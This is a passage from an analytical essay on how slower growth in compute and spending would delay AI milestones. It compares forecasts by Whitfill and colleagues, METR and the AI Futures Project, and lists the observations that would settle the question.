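The delay to an AI milestone is much shorter than four years if other inputs keep improving. Suppose that each year FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute on the slower path would still be growing almost sixfold a year in 2030, and a milestone reached that year on the steady path would come only nine months later on the slower one. This assumes that algorithms improve just as quickly when researchers have less computing power for experiments.

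### If algorithms slow down too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon of AI systems, a measure devised by METR. A system's time horizon is how long a person would take to do software tasks that the system can complete half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

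Their model has two parts. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Algorithms in turn improve through experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. In the long run this gives

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, then

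growth of time horizon = c × growth of total research compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of training computation. Time horizons rose with computation at similar rates in both families, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each set of measurements. But the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and the researchers don't treat evidence from two families as decisive.

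One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. Growth on that path stays close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon comes seven years later than on that trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the gains level off for large models, the delays grow further, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

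The same assumption lengthens the delays in the example above. If algorithms improve threefold a year on the steady path and slow down in proportion to compute on the other, the delay to the 2030 milestone grows from nine months to two years, and the delay to a milestone that the steady path would reach in 2035 grows from 2.4 years to 6.3. But by 2035 a single training run on the steady path would cost nearly $5 trillion, so that path is a poor baseline for milestones that far off.

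The forecast's dates may also be too late. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling trend, and a slowdown that begins in 2028 can't delay anything AI achieves before then. OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the projection the forecast relies on.

A more basic objection is that researchers can make progress without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45%, only slightly less than before the addition. But their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and progress accelerates without more chips. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leaves more room for other sources of progress. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of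 time horizons somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. It also describes substantial automation of AI research as likely once time horizons reach tens of hours, which could happen before the slowdown begins.

### What AI Futures assumes

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, expects AI to speed up research but also expects compute growth to slow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that chip production will grow 1.65 times a year and chip efficiency 1.35 times, so the world's AI computing power will grow about 2.25 times a year. The leading company's share of that power also grows about 1.5 times a year, so its own computing power grows 3.4 times. Because computation gets cheaper, the company's spending grows more slowly, at about 2.4 times a year.

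| Leading AI company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

The revenue forecast extends OpenAI's early growth, with some slowing, and assumes that customers will pay a lot for AI that works like a remote employee. It also draws on a study of how long the fastest-growing companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Doing so in four years would be a record, but the record time has been getting shorter. The forecast of OpenAI's costs was about right for 2025 and somewhat low for 2026.

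Growth in chip production falls from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so TSMC could increase their production quickly by giving them more of its existing lines. By 2027 they might use up to 40%, and further growth would depend more on new factories. The slowdown doesn't affect the dates in AI 2027, because the scenario has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027.

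Later work predicts that growth will fall further. Europe 2031, a scenario whose compute forecast draws heavily on AI 2027's, projects annual growth in the world's AI compute slowing from a factor of 3.4 in the past to about 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and says its assumptions match forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The 2.2 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but the two may measure different things, since Europe 2031 gives its totals in gigawatts of power.

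The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. On one forecaster's median settings, the date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff accounts for about one of those five years. Another comes from adding compute for experiments as an input to software progress, and about two from a smaller boost to research from AI itself. Other changes to the model's settings account for the rest.

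An update in 2026 kept the December assumptions about compute, although one of the forecasters had since come to expect more capital expenditure. It added revenue as one of three ways to estimate how capable AI has to be to automate coding. The leading company's revenue is assumed to rise tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so slower growth in compute holds back revenue by holding back capability. But the forecasters still set the path of compute in advance, so higher revenue doesn't pay for more chips as it would in reality. They assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, less than the tenfold growth Anthropic had recorded, because they expected growth to slow soon. Overall, their forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

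A slowdown delays the forecast milestone by about a year in the AI Futures model, five months in Crox's scenario, and four to seven years for the one-month horizons of Whitfill and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from when each forecast expects its milestone, because the effect of slower growth accumulates and delays later milestones more.

### What would settle it

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and each has an observation that would largely answer it.

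| Question | Spending or progress slows early if | Growth continues if | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers wait for returns before ordering more? | they order one generation of data centres at a time | they order several generations ahead | orders signed by the end of 2027 for capacity due in 2029 and 2030 |
| Does revenue keep up? | it grows more slowly than the cost of compute | it at least doubles each year | OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2027 and 2028 |
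| Are there chips left to take over? | the leading developers already use most of them | other companies still use more than half | the leading developers' share of operating AI compute |
| Can chip makers expand quickly? | growth depends on new factories | existing lines can still switch to AI chips | AI's share of advanced chip production, and deliveries of extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Do better algorithms need more compute? | progress falls in proportion to compute | researchers or AI systems make up the difference | algorithmic progress at a developer whose compute has stopped growing |

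Revenue will probably matter most until about 2028, because the leading developers can still take over other companies' chips if they have the money. After that, the supply of new chips is likely to matter more. The answer to the question about algorithms largely determines how much a slowdown in spending delays advanced AI, though it doesn't affect whether spending slows. This question also has the least evidence.

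None of these models includes voluntary pauses in training such as those of 2026, and the AI Futures Project states that its dates assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. A pause wouldn't show up clearly in spending, because a developer that stops training for a few months still has to pay for its data centres. Its largest run would come later, but its annual compute bill would stay much the same.
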